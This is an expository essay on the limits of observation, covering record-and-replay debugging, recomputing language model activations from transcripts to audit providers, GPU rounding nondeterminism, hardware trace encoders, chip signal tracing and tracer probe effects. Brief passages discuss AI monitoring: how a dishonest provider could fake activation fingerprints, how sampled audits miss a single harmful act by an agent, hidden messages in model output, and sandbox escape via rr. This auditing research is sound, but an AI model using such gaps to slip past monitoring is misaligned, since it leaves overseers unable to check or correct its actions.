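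A smaller log might let the threads keep running in parallel. Navarro Leija and Jeffrey (2019), in *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures*, tried this at Mozilla with Servo, an experimental browser engine whose threads communicate mostly by messages. They logged the sender of each message and when it arrived, and left out the contents. The median log was only 78.5 kilobytes. But Servo also depends on things outside the log, such as timers and network traffic, and a replay can diverge from the original run when these differ. Of 32 unreliable tests, some became much more consistent, some got worse and several never finished, which they attributed to bugs in their own code. They called the results disappointing.

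rr assumes that the program isn't trying to subvert the recording, and a malicious program could exploit rr to escape from a sandbox. It also disables a program's direct access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run.

### Replaying a language model

A language model is easier to record than a browser in one respect. For each token, the model computes layers of activations from all the text so far, ending with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks one token, usually using random numbers. Only the prompt and the random draws are unpredictable, and the outcome of each draw appears in the text as the chosen token.

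An observer who has the weights can recompute every activation from the prompt, the sampled tokens and settings such as the numerical precision. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) explains that she can feed in the prompt and output together as one long input and get the activations at every position in a single pass, without generating the text again one token at a time.

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. In a modern model, one layer's activations at one token are a list of at least 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, and a model has many layers. An observer who has the weights and enough computing power can still recover all the activations from the text, just as the observer of the doubling system could follow an enormous number with one bit per step. She needs every token, including any working that the developer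 hides from users and anything the model read from a search engine or another program.

All of this assumes that the same calculation gives the same result twice. On GPUs it often doesn't.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The next number above 1 in BF16 is 1.0078125. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

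A GPU splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Because of rounding, the numbers a model computes for one user can therefore vary slightly with how many other people are using it at the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could use these rounding differences to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

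These differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, with no random sampling. In one run it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it picked "know". In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have". From there on, each run was continuing a different text.

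Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning was the worst affected. In BF16, over 90% of its answers on a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a competition test of 30 problems, its score had a standard deviation across set-ups of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on the same test.

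FP32 takes twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Another approach is to fix the order of addition. Karvonen and colleagues report that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. In a September 2025 post, the company traced the differences mainly to batch size and published GPU routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch. With these routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical to the last bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication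 alone, and adds that the results still depend on the type of GPU. A later system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, checks it afterwards and goes back where the check fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs exact repetition, but it too works only within one type of GPU.

Most of this trouble comes from generating the text again from the prompt. Rounding matters much less when activations are recomputed from a finished transcript, because the transcript supplies the next token at every position, even where rounding would have changed the choice. The recomputed activations differ slightly from the originals, but the text stays the same. The recorded tokens serve the same purpose as the encoder's bits in the data-rate theorem.

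### Checking a transcript by recomputation

Karvonen and colleagues measured how well this works in practice. They wanted to know whether a company that sells access to a model is running the model it advertises. The company could save money by *quantizing* the weights, which means storing them less precisely. Faults can also be accidental. The researchers mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks.

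Their first method, Token-DiFR, needs only the text and the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

z_i = score_i + T × noise_i

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A checker with the seed knows the noise exactly. She recomputes the scores, finds the token that should have won, and measures by how much the provider's token falls short of it. If the two tokens are the same, the shortfall is zero. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The checker then averages the shortfall over many tokens and compares it with honest runs on various kinds of hardware.

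They tried this on three models, with about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. The method could detect weights quantized to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Milder quantization, which affected only the model's stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

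The test was worse at detecting small changes when the hardware varied. For the largest model, the standard version could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker used the same set-up as the provider, but not when the honest runs came from different GPUs. One software package, even when run honestly, also produced differences as large as those from the milder quantization. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison and concluded that users must decide which differences to accept as noise.

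In their second method, the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations at each token, and the checker compares it with her own. Two tokens are then enough to detect the 4-bit weights. In the hardest case they tested, the fingerprint took 7.25 bytes per token. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the activations match the text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send fingerprints that pass. Checking the tokens against the seed prevents most of this cheating, because it leaves the provider almost no choice of text. A parallel project by Rinberg and colleagues uses the same check to detect messages hidden in a model's output.

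None of these experiments tested whether recomputed activations are close enough to the originals for every purpose an auditor might have. They suggest that the error is small, since a crude change to the weights can be distinguished from it after two tokens.

### What a replay costs and when it arrives

A replay can only cover what has already happened, so it can't give the advance warning that Yampolskiy asks for. If an AI agent has deleted a database, the auditor can recover the activations that led up to the command, but the database is gone. In principle, a second computer could follow just behind a running model and hold back risky actions until it had finished checking, though this would cause some delay.

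Replay also requires the model's weights. Anyone can run these checks on a model whose weights are public, and Karvonen and colleagues did so for several companies that offer one of Meta's Llama models. For most of the leading commercial models, an auditor with black-box access doesn't have the weights and so can't replay the transcript. A provider could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that the provider did the computation correctly while keeping parts of it secret. By one estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite, this would take more than a month for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The proof also wouldn't give the auditor any activations to examine.

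Recomputing everything doubles the arithmetic but not the time, because a GPU can process many tokens of a finished text at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times, so the second pass might take between a fifth and a third as long as generating the text did. They suggest checking a random sample, which makes sense for a fault that affects every answer, such as quantized weights. Sampling is a poor way to catch a single harmful act, because an auditor who recomputes one transcript in a hundred has a 99% chance of missing the one that contains it.

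A million tokens at 17 bits each take up only about 2 megabytes, so a developer can keep every transcript and decide later which ones to recompute, as long as it also keeps the weights of every model version it has run.

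## Two microprocessors: one seen through its pins, one seen in full

A replay shows what a working computer does with the recorded inputs. That doesn't help an engineer who suspects the chip itself is faulty, because the chip may have done something different. She needs information from the chip while it runs, and that information has to leave through the pins or be stored in memory already built into the chip.

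### Rent's rule

In the 1960s E. F. Rent, who worked at IBM, noticed a pattern in the company's circuit designs. It relates *T*, the number of connections between a block of circuitry and the outside, to *g*, the number of logic gates inside the block. (A gate is a small circuit that combines bits, for example by outputting 1 only if both its inputs are 1.) Engineers call the pattern *Rent's rule*:

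T = t × g^p

Here *t* and *p* are constants for a given kind of design, and *p* is generally between 0.5 and 0.8. If *p* is 0.6, a block with 1,000 times as many gates has only about 63 times as many connections, so it has about 16 times as many gates per connection.

The number of external connections grows more slowly than the number of gates because designers place gates that exchange signals close together, so most wires start and end inside the same block. If wires joined gates at random, *p* would be close to 1. The rule is only an empirical regularity, and it doesn't account for speed, which designers can raise to send more bits through each pin. But a chip needs most of its pins for power, memory and other devices, which leaves few for an observer.

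### Recording a program's path

Many processors include a *trace encoder*, a circuit that compresses a record of the instructions the processor has completed and sends it out. Arm's version is the Embedded Trace Macrocell (ETM) and Intel's is Processor Trace. The compression works because the observer already has the program's code and can infer most of the path from it. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, describe an encoder for RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set, and explain how a decoder on another computer rebuilds the path:

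1. The decoder starts from a known address and reads the program's code from there. Most instructions simply lead to the next one, so the trace can leave them out.
2. At a conditional branch, the trace supplies one bit for the path taken.
3. Some jumps go to an address that the program computes as it runs. The trace has to supply that address, which the encoder shortens by sending only how it differs from an earlier one.
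4. When a subroutine finishes, the program normally returns to the place that called it. If the decoder keeps a list of calls, the encoder can leave out the return address as well.
5. From time to time, the encoder sends a full address so that the decoder can find its place again after a gap.

A loop of ten instructions that ends in a conditional branch therefore takes one bit per pass, or 0.1 bits per instruction. A program that keeps jumping to computed addresses needs many more. Weiss and Schulz measured from 0.21 to 4.90 bits per instruction on the same hardware with the same settings, depending on the program.

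In *Efficient Trace for RISC-V* (2025), Laghi, Manoni and colleagues compared their own encoder's output with a trace containing every instruction in full. The encoder's output was 95.1% smaller on average, or about 1.6 bits per 32-bit instruction. The reduction ranged from 85.2% on a timer test to 99.8% on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers.

The decoder needs the exact code that ran, and its list of calls has to match the encoder's. When Weiss and Schulz traced a system running Linux, the standard decoder failed the first time the operating system switched processes, because the next return no longer matched the list. They had to extend the decoder to follow process switches, the kind of event they most wanted to see.

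### How many cores one port can follow

A modern chip usually has several *cores*, each running its own stream of instructions. How many an observer can follow at once depends on how much she wants to know about each. ARM's *CoreSight Technology System Design Guide* (2010) gives typical figures for the company's trace encoders. Recording the path alone takes 1.2 bits per instruction, and recording the path with the exact timing of each step takes 6. A trace that includes data takes 4 bits per instruction plus 40 bits for every transfer between the processor and memory.

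A port with 32 data pins that runs at 250 MHz and sends one bit per pin per clock cycle can carry 8 gigabits a second. The protocol that lets several cores share the port adds 6% to the traffic, which leaves about 7.5 gigabits a second for the trace. If each core completes a billion instructions a second and one instruction in four transfers data, the full trace takes 4 + 40/4 = 14 bits per instruction. The table also includes the two extremes that Weiss and Schulz measured on their encoder.

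| Contents of the trace | Bits per instruction | Cores one port can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Path only, easiest workload | 0.21 | 35 |
| Path only, typical | 1.2 | 6 |
| Path only, hardest workload | 4.90 | 1 |
| Path and exact timing | 6 | 1 |
| Path and data | 14 | about half of one |

Adding data to the trace makes it much larger. The decoder follows the program's code but doesn't do its arithmetic, so the trace has to include each data value. A replay tool would recompute most of these values from the recorded inputs.

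Engineers usually leave some spare capacity because traces come in bursts. Arm recommends 2 bits for every cycle of the core's clock, according to *How to calculate the minimum trace line number for Arm parallel trace*, a support page from the debugging equipment maker Lauterbach. By that rule, the port in the example has enough capacity for four cores. Small devices have much less capacity. Lauterbach's recorder for small Arm processors accepts up to four data pins at 400 megabits a second each, or 1.6 gigabits a second in total, according to its *MicroTrace for Cortex-M User’s Guide* (2024). That is enough for the path of one core in the example, but only about a ninth of what its path and data need together.

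A small queue inside the chip can absorb short bursts. In one ARM example, a 4-bit port with a 21-byte queue can keep up with a burst that would need an 8-bit port if the queue held only 13 bytes. When the queue overflows, part of the trace is lost. Weiss and Schulz warn that one unnoticed missing message can invalidate every conclusion from a recording, so their encoder marks each loss and then gives the decoder a new starting point.

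Hardware tracing barely disturbs the program. The Linux kernel documentation's *Coresight* page explains that trace data on Arm chips travels on its own bus, and Laghi and colleagues found that their encoder didn't reduce the processor's clock speed. Software tracing, by contrast, slows the program it records. The main drawback of a hardware encoder is the chip area it needs. Laghi and colleagues' tracing system takes up about 10% of the area of the processor core it traces, and the designs that Weiss and Schulz compare, including their own, range from about 1% to 15%.

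### Reading what comes out

A trace exported from the chip may contain more data than the observer can use. *AutoFDO and ARM Trace*, a guide to using traces to make programs run faster, estimates that a 2 GHz core produces about 256 megabytes of trace a second, or over 900 gigabytes an hour. It recommends recording about 5,000 cycles out of every 50 million, which reduces the data to a few megabytes a minute. That sample is enough to show where a program spends most of its time, but a fault that occurs once, at an unpredictable moment, has only about one chance in 10,000 of being in it.

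Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, report that software usually processes a trace several orders of magnitude more slowly than the chip produces it. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, one second of recording takes almost 17 minutes to process, so engineers keep recordings short. They propose extra hardware that checks the trace against a specification as it arrives and starts more detailed analysis only when it finds a violation. This hardware could run indefinitely because the trace doesn't have to be stored first. Like the comparison circuit beside the register, it can detect only what was specified in advance.

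### A memory inside the chip

If the port is too slow, the chip can instead store the trace in an on-chip buffer to be read out later. The buffer can take in data much faster than pins can send it out, but it fills quickly. ARM reports that most designs use between 4 and 16 kilobytes. At 1.2 bits per instruction, 16 kilobytes hold the path of about 109,000 instructions, which the core in the example runs in about a tenth of a millisecond. If the trace also includes data, the same buffer covers fewer than 10,000 instructions.

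The engineer therefore has to choose which moment to record. The buffer continually overwrites its oldest contents, and a *trigger*, an event she specifies in advance, starts a countdown to the end of recording. A shorter countdown leaves more of the buffer for what happened before the trigger and less for what happened after. If the problem began a millisecond before the trigger, the buffer has already overwritten the evidence.

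A record of instructions may also miss the fault if it is in circuitry that no instruction exposes directly. During *post-silicon validation*, the testing of newly manufactured chips, engineers therefore record individual signals too. They mostly choose signals from *flip-flops*, circuits that each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. According to *Feature-based Signal Selection for Post-silicon Debug using Machine Learning*, they can trace a few hundred signals out of billions.

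Engineers then use the circuit diagram to try to infer the signals they did not record. Suppose a gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If they recorded a 0 on either input, the output must have been 0. If they recorded a 1 on the output, both inputs must have been 1. From a 0 on the output, they can infer only that at least one input was 0. Because flip-flops carry bits from one cycle to the next, they can also use a value recorded at one moment to infer values just before or after it.

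Rahmani and Mishra, in *Efficient Signal Selection using Fine-grained Combination of Scan and Trace Buffers*, define a *restoration ratio* for judging a choice of signals:

restoration ratio = (recorded values + inferred values) / recorded values

Their example is a circuit with eight flip-flops, which hold 64 values in total over eight cycles. The buffer can store two bits per cycle. An earlier method recorded one flip-flop at every cycle and two others at every second cycle. The engineer can work out 20 more values from these 16 recorded values, which makes 36 known values and a ratio of 2.25. With a buffer of the same width, Rahmani and Mishra instead record two flip-flops at every second cycle and three others at every third. The engineer then has 17 recorded values and knows 55 of the 64.

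Results on larger circuits vary a great deal. *Feature-based Signal Selection for Post-silicon Debug using Machine Learning* reports a ratio of 47.15 for a test circuit with 1,728 flip-flops, of which the buffer recorded 32. On average, the engineer knows the values of about 1,509 flip-flops at each cycle, or 87% of the circuit, with 32 recorded and 1,477 inferred. Recording only 8 would have given her about 1,495, so the other 24 add only about 14. On another circuit, with 6,642 flip-flops, the same method also recorded 32 but restored only about 548, so the engineer knows less than 9% of the circuit. As with the rotating register and the combination lock, the wiring matters far more than the size. These averages come from simulations with random inputs, so real faults may be harder or easier to see.

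The buffer for the larger width stores 32 bits per cycle for about 4,000 cycles, which takes 16 kilobytes. At the usual six transistors per bit, the memory alone needs nearly 800,000 transistors. Tummala, Liu and Vemuri note in *Signal Selection Heuristics for Post-Silicon Validation* that such buffers also increase power consumption, and that the extra transistors and power limit how many signals engineers can record.

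### What a poor choice of signals misses

There are about 10^68 ways to choose 32 flip-flops out of 1,728, so designers rely on shortcuts, some much worse than others. *Feature-based Signal Selection for Post-silicon Debug using Machine Learning* compares several on a circuit with 1,452 flip-flops and a buffer that records 8 of them. An engineer can work out the values of 216 flip-flops per cycle from the signals chosen by one older method, and about 1,022 from those chosen by the paper's new method. The older method therefore leaves about 800 more flip-flops unknown in each cycle, and the fault could be in any of them.

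*A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug (2020)* explains that designers connect a few thousand signals for observation before manufacture, and that engineers send a small subset of these to the chip's interface during testing. To observe any other signal, they have to wait for the next version of the chip.

A high restoration ratio can also be misleading. In a chain of 1,000 flip-flops where each passes its bit to the next at every cycle, recording the last one reveals nearly everything about the other 999, so the ratio is close to 1,000. But if the fault is in another part of the chip, the engineer learns nothing about it. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2015) is about the limitations of restoration as a guide.

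Engineers can instead choose which messages between parts of the chip to record, based on how much they reveal about the chip's tasks. In *Feature Engineering for Scalable Application-Level Post-Silicon Debugging (2021)*, this narrowed the search for a fault to at most 6.11% of the possible sequences of events, and to 0.31% when the selection made fuller use of the buffer. The engineer may know far fewer bits this way, but they help her because someone who understood the chip chose them.

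### A processor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a processor to which none of these limits applied. Many neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, and that larger recordings and better algorithms would reveal how the brain processes information. Nobody could check this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely.

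Their chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Game System. An earlier project had dissolved the packaging with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the circuit from the images. The resulting map contains 3,510 transistors and their connections, plus about 1,000 simpler transistors that the project inferred. A simulator built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

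This amounts to about 1.5 gigabytes (12 gigabits) of state a second, more than the 32-pin port could carry. The recording covered the whole processor, and its state didn't have to pass through pins because the processor existed only in simulation. The researchers could also stop the simulator, copy its state, or damage one transistor and run it again, without disturbing the original run.

The researchers simulated ten seconds each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron that "spiked" when it switched on. Nobody played the games. The simulator had no working controls and ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with over a million on the real chip.

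### What the analyses found

In the first analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types using only their connections, as researchers sort neurons into cell types. The groups included transistors that hold a bit, ones that mostly invert a signal, and ones that control access to the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

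Jonas and Kording then simulated the equivalent of brain damage by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. About 1,560 transistors proved essential to all three games, and about as many made no difference to any of them. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which that game needs in a particular way, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are specific to *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game would probably produce a different list.

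They also looked for *tuning*, the tendency of a neuron to respond most strongly to a certain stimulus. They compared the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. None of the five they examined was directly related to the pixel's brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

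Most pairs of transistors showed little or no correlation, which suggested that transistors worked independently. But assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions of how many transistors in a group of 64 would switch on at the same time. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings. In the processor, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and indicate little about how information flows.

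The last two methods gave more accurate results. *Granger causality* tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

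The other was dimension reduction, which approximates the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, the number that gave the most interpretable results for *Space Invaders*. Two of them closely followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but they don't show what the processor does with the data it reads.

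### Why this fell short of understanding

Jonas and Kording could describe a good answer because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to switch on other parts, such as registers and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. At each level, an engineer can describe what a part does with its inputs without mentioning every component inside it. None of the analyses produced such a hierarchy.

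"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" discusses one test of understanding: whether someone could describe a part accurately enough to build a working synthetic replacement. A list of the transistors that *Donkey Kong* can't run without wouldn't be enough to replace the adder they belong to. The simulator reproduces every step but isn't an explanation either, so an observer can have complete data and predict the machine's behavior perfectly without understanding how it works.

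Even the successes depended on already knowing how the chip worked. Jonas and Kording recognised the clock by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and their knowledge of the chip also let them sort the true causal links from the false ones. An observer with only the recordings would have had no way to tell which findings to believe.

### Objections to the comparison

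Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their results may not apply to brains, which differ from processors in several ways. Neurons are analogue and have many more inputs than transistors, and a brain does far more in parallel. A brain region may also be more specialised than any part of the 6502, in which case studying its tuning or the effects of damage would reveal more. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, deterministic and completely accessible. Their argument is reasonable for methods that failed for reasons unrelated to the chip's design, such as inferring a transistor's role from its correlation with a pixel. It is weaker for methods that rely on a division of labour the 6502 lacks.

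The experiments are also open to criticism. All three games were only starting up, so the data missed much of what the processor can do. Loading a game also involves nearly every part of the processor at once. Jonas and Kording admit that the damage experiments would have meant more if the processor had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Such a program is easy to write for a 6502, but they didn't use one because neuroscientists can't yet isolate one computation in a brain. They also describe their use of the methods as naïve, and their dimension reduction allowed only for linear relationships, although transistors aren't linear.

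Jonas and Kording recommend controlling exactly what code runs while a part is damaged, and developing methods that search for a hierarchy or compare several processors. Their most telling suggestion is to use theory. If they had known just that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They therefore conclude only that neuroscientists studying a microprocessor "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking."

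### Exchanging the two observers

The engineer was limited by the trace port's data rate. She had the program and knew what every instruction meant, so 1.2 bits per instruction were enough for her to follow the program's path, and she could have used more if the port had carried it. Jonas and Kording had ten times as many bits per second from a much smaller processor, but they had difficulty interpreting the recordings because they had chosen to approach them without the engineer's knowledge of the design.

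If the observers exchanged places, the engineer, with the 6502's manual and the code of *Space Invaders*, could follow the game from its branches and computed jumps and ignore nearly all of the 12 gigabits. A neuroscientist with a faster trace port but no code or manual would receive a stream of branch bits without knowing what they referred to.

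## A concurrent program under a tracer

A processor's trace encoder barely disturbs the program it records, but most programmers have to use a software *tracer* instead. A tracer adds instructions to the program or the operating system to record events as they happen. These instructions run on the same processor as the program and compete with it for time, memory and disk.

A tracer can change the results of a *concurrent* program, in which several threads run at once and share data. A program that does one thing at a time usually produces the same results under a tracer, only more slowly.

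### A lost update

Suppose two threads, A and B, each add one to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter into a register, adds one to the register and writes the result back. These three steps are 10 nanoseconds apart, and B starts 10 nanoseconds after A.

| Time | Thread A | Thread B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ns | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 10 ns | adds one, making 1 | reads 0 | 0 |
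| 20 ns | writes 1 | adds one, making 1 | 1 |
| 30 ns | | writes 1 | 1 |

The counter should now be 2, but it is 1 because B read it before A had written to it, so B's write replaced A's update with the same number. These six steps can happen in 20 possible orders, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other begins give the right answer. The program may still count correctly nearly all the time, because it goes wrong only if the threads start less than 20 nanoseconds apart.

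A programmer suspects B and adds a logging call just before B reads the counter. If the call takes 1,000 nanoseconds, B reads the counter at 1,010 nanoseconds, long after A has written its 1, so B writes 2 and the fault disappears. When she removes the logging call, the fault comes back.

If she puts the call in thread A instead, between the read and the write, the gap between them grows from 20 nanoseconds to 1,020. The program then loses an update if B starts between 20 nanoseconds before A and 1,020 nanoseconds after it. That window is 26 times as wide as before, so the same logging call makes the fault much more common.

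She could also log both threads. If both calls run at once and take equally long, the delays cancel out and the original fault remains. But many logs use a *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time. B's call then can't start until A's finishes, so B reads the counter at 2,000 nanoseconds and the fault disappears again.

*Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) defines a *data race* as a fault in which two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. The paper warns that an ordinary debugger can make the symptoms vanish or replace them with different ones. Programmers call a fault whose symptoms change in this way a "Heisenbug".

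The probe effect was already a main concern in Gait's *A debugger for concurrent programs* (1985). Gait put synchronisation errors into some programs to see whether an experimental debugger would mask them. In those examples, the debugger didn't interfere with finding the errors. Gait then studied the effect directly by inserting delays of various lengths into concurrent programs. According to Orton's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Dynamic analysis for concurrency optimisation* (2022), these experiments showed that delays affect whether and when synchronisation errors occur. The two findings are compatible because, as with the counter, a delay matters only if it moves the threads into or out of the dangerous window. A few programs in which nothing changed are therefore weak evidence that a debugger is safe.

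### What each event costs

The time a tracer adds depends mostly on how many events it records and how much it records about each. Watson (2022) demonstrates this in *Kernels and Tracing*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, using DTrace, a tool that inserts recording code into a running operating system. Watson used dd, a simple copy command, to copy 10 megabytes of zeros to a destination that discards them, and ran it 11 times with each setting.

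| What DTrace recorded | Average running time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 s | |
| Number of memory allocations | 0.21 s | none detectable |
| Number of lock operations | 0.43 s | 109% |
| Number of lock operations, dd only | 0.56 s | 168% |
| Lock operations with call stacks | 1.46 s | 602% |
| Lock operations with call stacks, dd only | 1.51 s | 627% |

The copy involved 6 memory allocations but about 170,000 lock operations. Counting one lock operation therefore took about 1.3 microseconds. Also recording the *call stack*, the list of functions in progress, raised this to about 7.4 microseconds. Counting only dd's lock operations was slower, presumably because DTrace then had to check the program's name at every lock operation.

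Watson chose this workload because it shows high overhead. The command does almost nothing except enter and leave the operating system, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary programs. The overhead per event is more useful, because a programmer can multiply it by the number of events in her own program.

*Benchmarking the Overhead of Distributed Tracing Agents* (Reichelt, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured seven popular agents, add-ons that insert recording code into Java programs. The test was a function that calls itself until ten calls are in progress and otherwise does nothing. On a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen processor, all ten calls took 64 nanoseconds without a tracer and 3,621 nanoseconds, 56 times as long, with OpenTelemetry, the industry standard. The same test took about two to three and a half times as long on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The two fastest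 and two slowest agents kept their places there, but the three in between reversed order.

Five of the seven agents recorded everything they were supposed to. Among these five, each extra call added from 134 nanoseconds with Kieker to 657 with inspectIT. OpenTelemetry added 315. For a function that does a millisecond of work, 315 nanoseconds is an overhead of 0.03%. But even Kieker's 134 nanoseconds is several times the 20-nanosecond window in the counter example, so a tracer whose effect on total running time is too small to measure could still hide the lost update.

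Reichelt and colleagues found that some of the overhead came from avoidable work, such as needless copying of data. Another agent, SkyWalking, reads the clock six times per call, four of them only to time its own recording code.

### Uneven delays

Orton argues that a tracer delays some parts of a program more than others, because it causes a delay only when there is an event to record, and some parts produce far more events. Orton therefore objects to engineers' usual practice of stating a tracer's overhead as a single percentage, as if the tracer were a slower computer that delayed everything equally.

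Suppose a program runs one thread for 10 seconds and then eight threads for another 10, an average of 4.5 threads. A tracer that adds 5 seconds to each phase leaves the average at 4.5. If it adds all 10 seconds to the first phase, the average falls to 3.3, and if it adds them to the second, the average rises to 5.7. The overhead is 50% in all three cases, but an engineer relying on the trace would reach a different conclusion about the program each time.

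Orton looked for this effect in a commercial Java server that had about 500,000 lines of code and had been in production for five years. To add extra work at every event, the tracer could compute a chosen number of hashes, which used up processor time, or allocate a chosen amount of memory. Orton ran each configuration 20 times with the same simulated requests and compared it with a baseline that recorded only the events needed to count threads. The baseline was also traced, so the comparison may understate the total disturbance.

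Extra computation at each event made the server seem to use fewer threads. One part of its work ran mainly on a single thread and produced many events. With 1,000 hashes per event, this part stretched from about 30% to about 95% of the way through the run. The number of waiting threads fell more than the number of active ones, which made the server look more efficient than it was.

Orton then moved the extra computation to the database-access functions, which the server mostly calls from background threads. With this change, the server seemed to use more threads than in the baseline. The maximum number of threads in use at once also changed, but it did not always rise and fall with the overhead, which suggests that the server was scheduling its tasks differently.

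These opposite results are good evidence that it matters where the delays fall. They don't isolate evenness as a cause, because the two configurations also differed in which events they recorded and how many. Isolating it would require a baseline in which the tracer slowed every part of the system equally, and Orton argues that nobody can build one for a real program. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency*, a peer-reviewed paper on this work, still calls evenness a key and underappreciated dimension of overhead. The evidence comes from one server running one workload.

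Orton also fed the traces to a program that suggests ways to improve a server's use of threads. As overhead grew, the program's estimates of how much each change would help became less accurate, but it still correctly identified many changes as beneficial.

### Memory, caches and compiled code

A tracer's records can also take up space in the processor's *caches*, small memories that hold recently used data and are much faster than main memory. The program may then have to fetch its own data from main memory again, which can slow it down even while the tracer is idle.

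In some of Orton's tests, the tracer allocated memory at every event and never freed it. This distorted the server's use of threads about as much as the extra work in the database functions did, but added much less to its running time. A developer who checked only for a slowdown would have missed the distortion.

Adding recording code can change the machine code that the compiler produces for lines the programmer hasn't touched. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, points out that the new code needs registers, so the compiler may assign registers differently in the rest of the same subprogram.

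The problem is worse with a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code and optimizes it while the program runs. For example, the compiler may copy a short function into the place that calls it. Recording code inside the function can prevent this, and a profiler may then report that the program spends its time in a function that would normally have been merged into its caller. *Towards Realistic Results for Instrumentation-Based Profilers for JIT-Compiled Systems* (Burchell, Larose and Marr, 2024) proposes inserting the recording code late in compilation, after the main optimizations. This method had a median overhead of 23.3%, orders of magnitude less than standard profilers of the same type, although it reached 464% on one program.

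### Competition for the channel

A tracer usually sends its records to a disk or over a network, which the program may also need to use. *DepGraph* (2021) measured the effect of recording every available event in the Linux kernel. A program that only computed took 1% longer, but one that mainly used the disk took 42% longer, because the tracer was writing to the same disk. A mixture of the two took 23.5% longer.

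The speed of the disk that stores the trace also affects how long a traced program takes to run. In *Capturing High-level Nondeterminism in Concurrent Programs for Practical Concurrency Model Agnostic Record & Replay* (2021), the test programs took 31% longer on average when their traces went to a spinning hard disk instead of a solid-state drive, and the worst case took more than twice as long.

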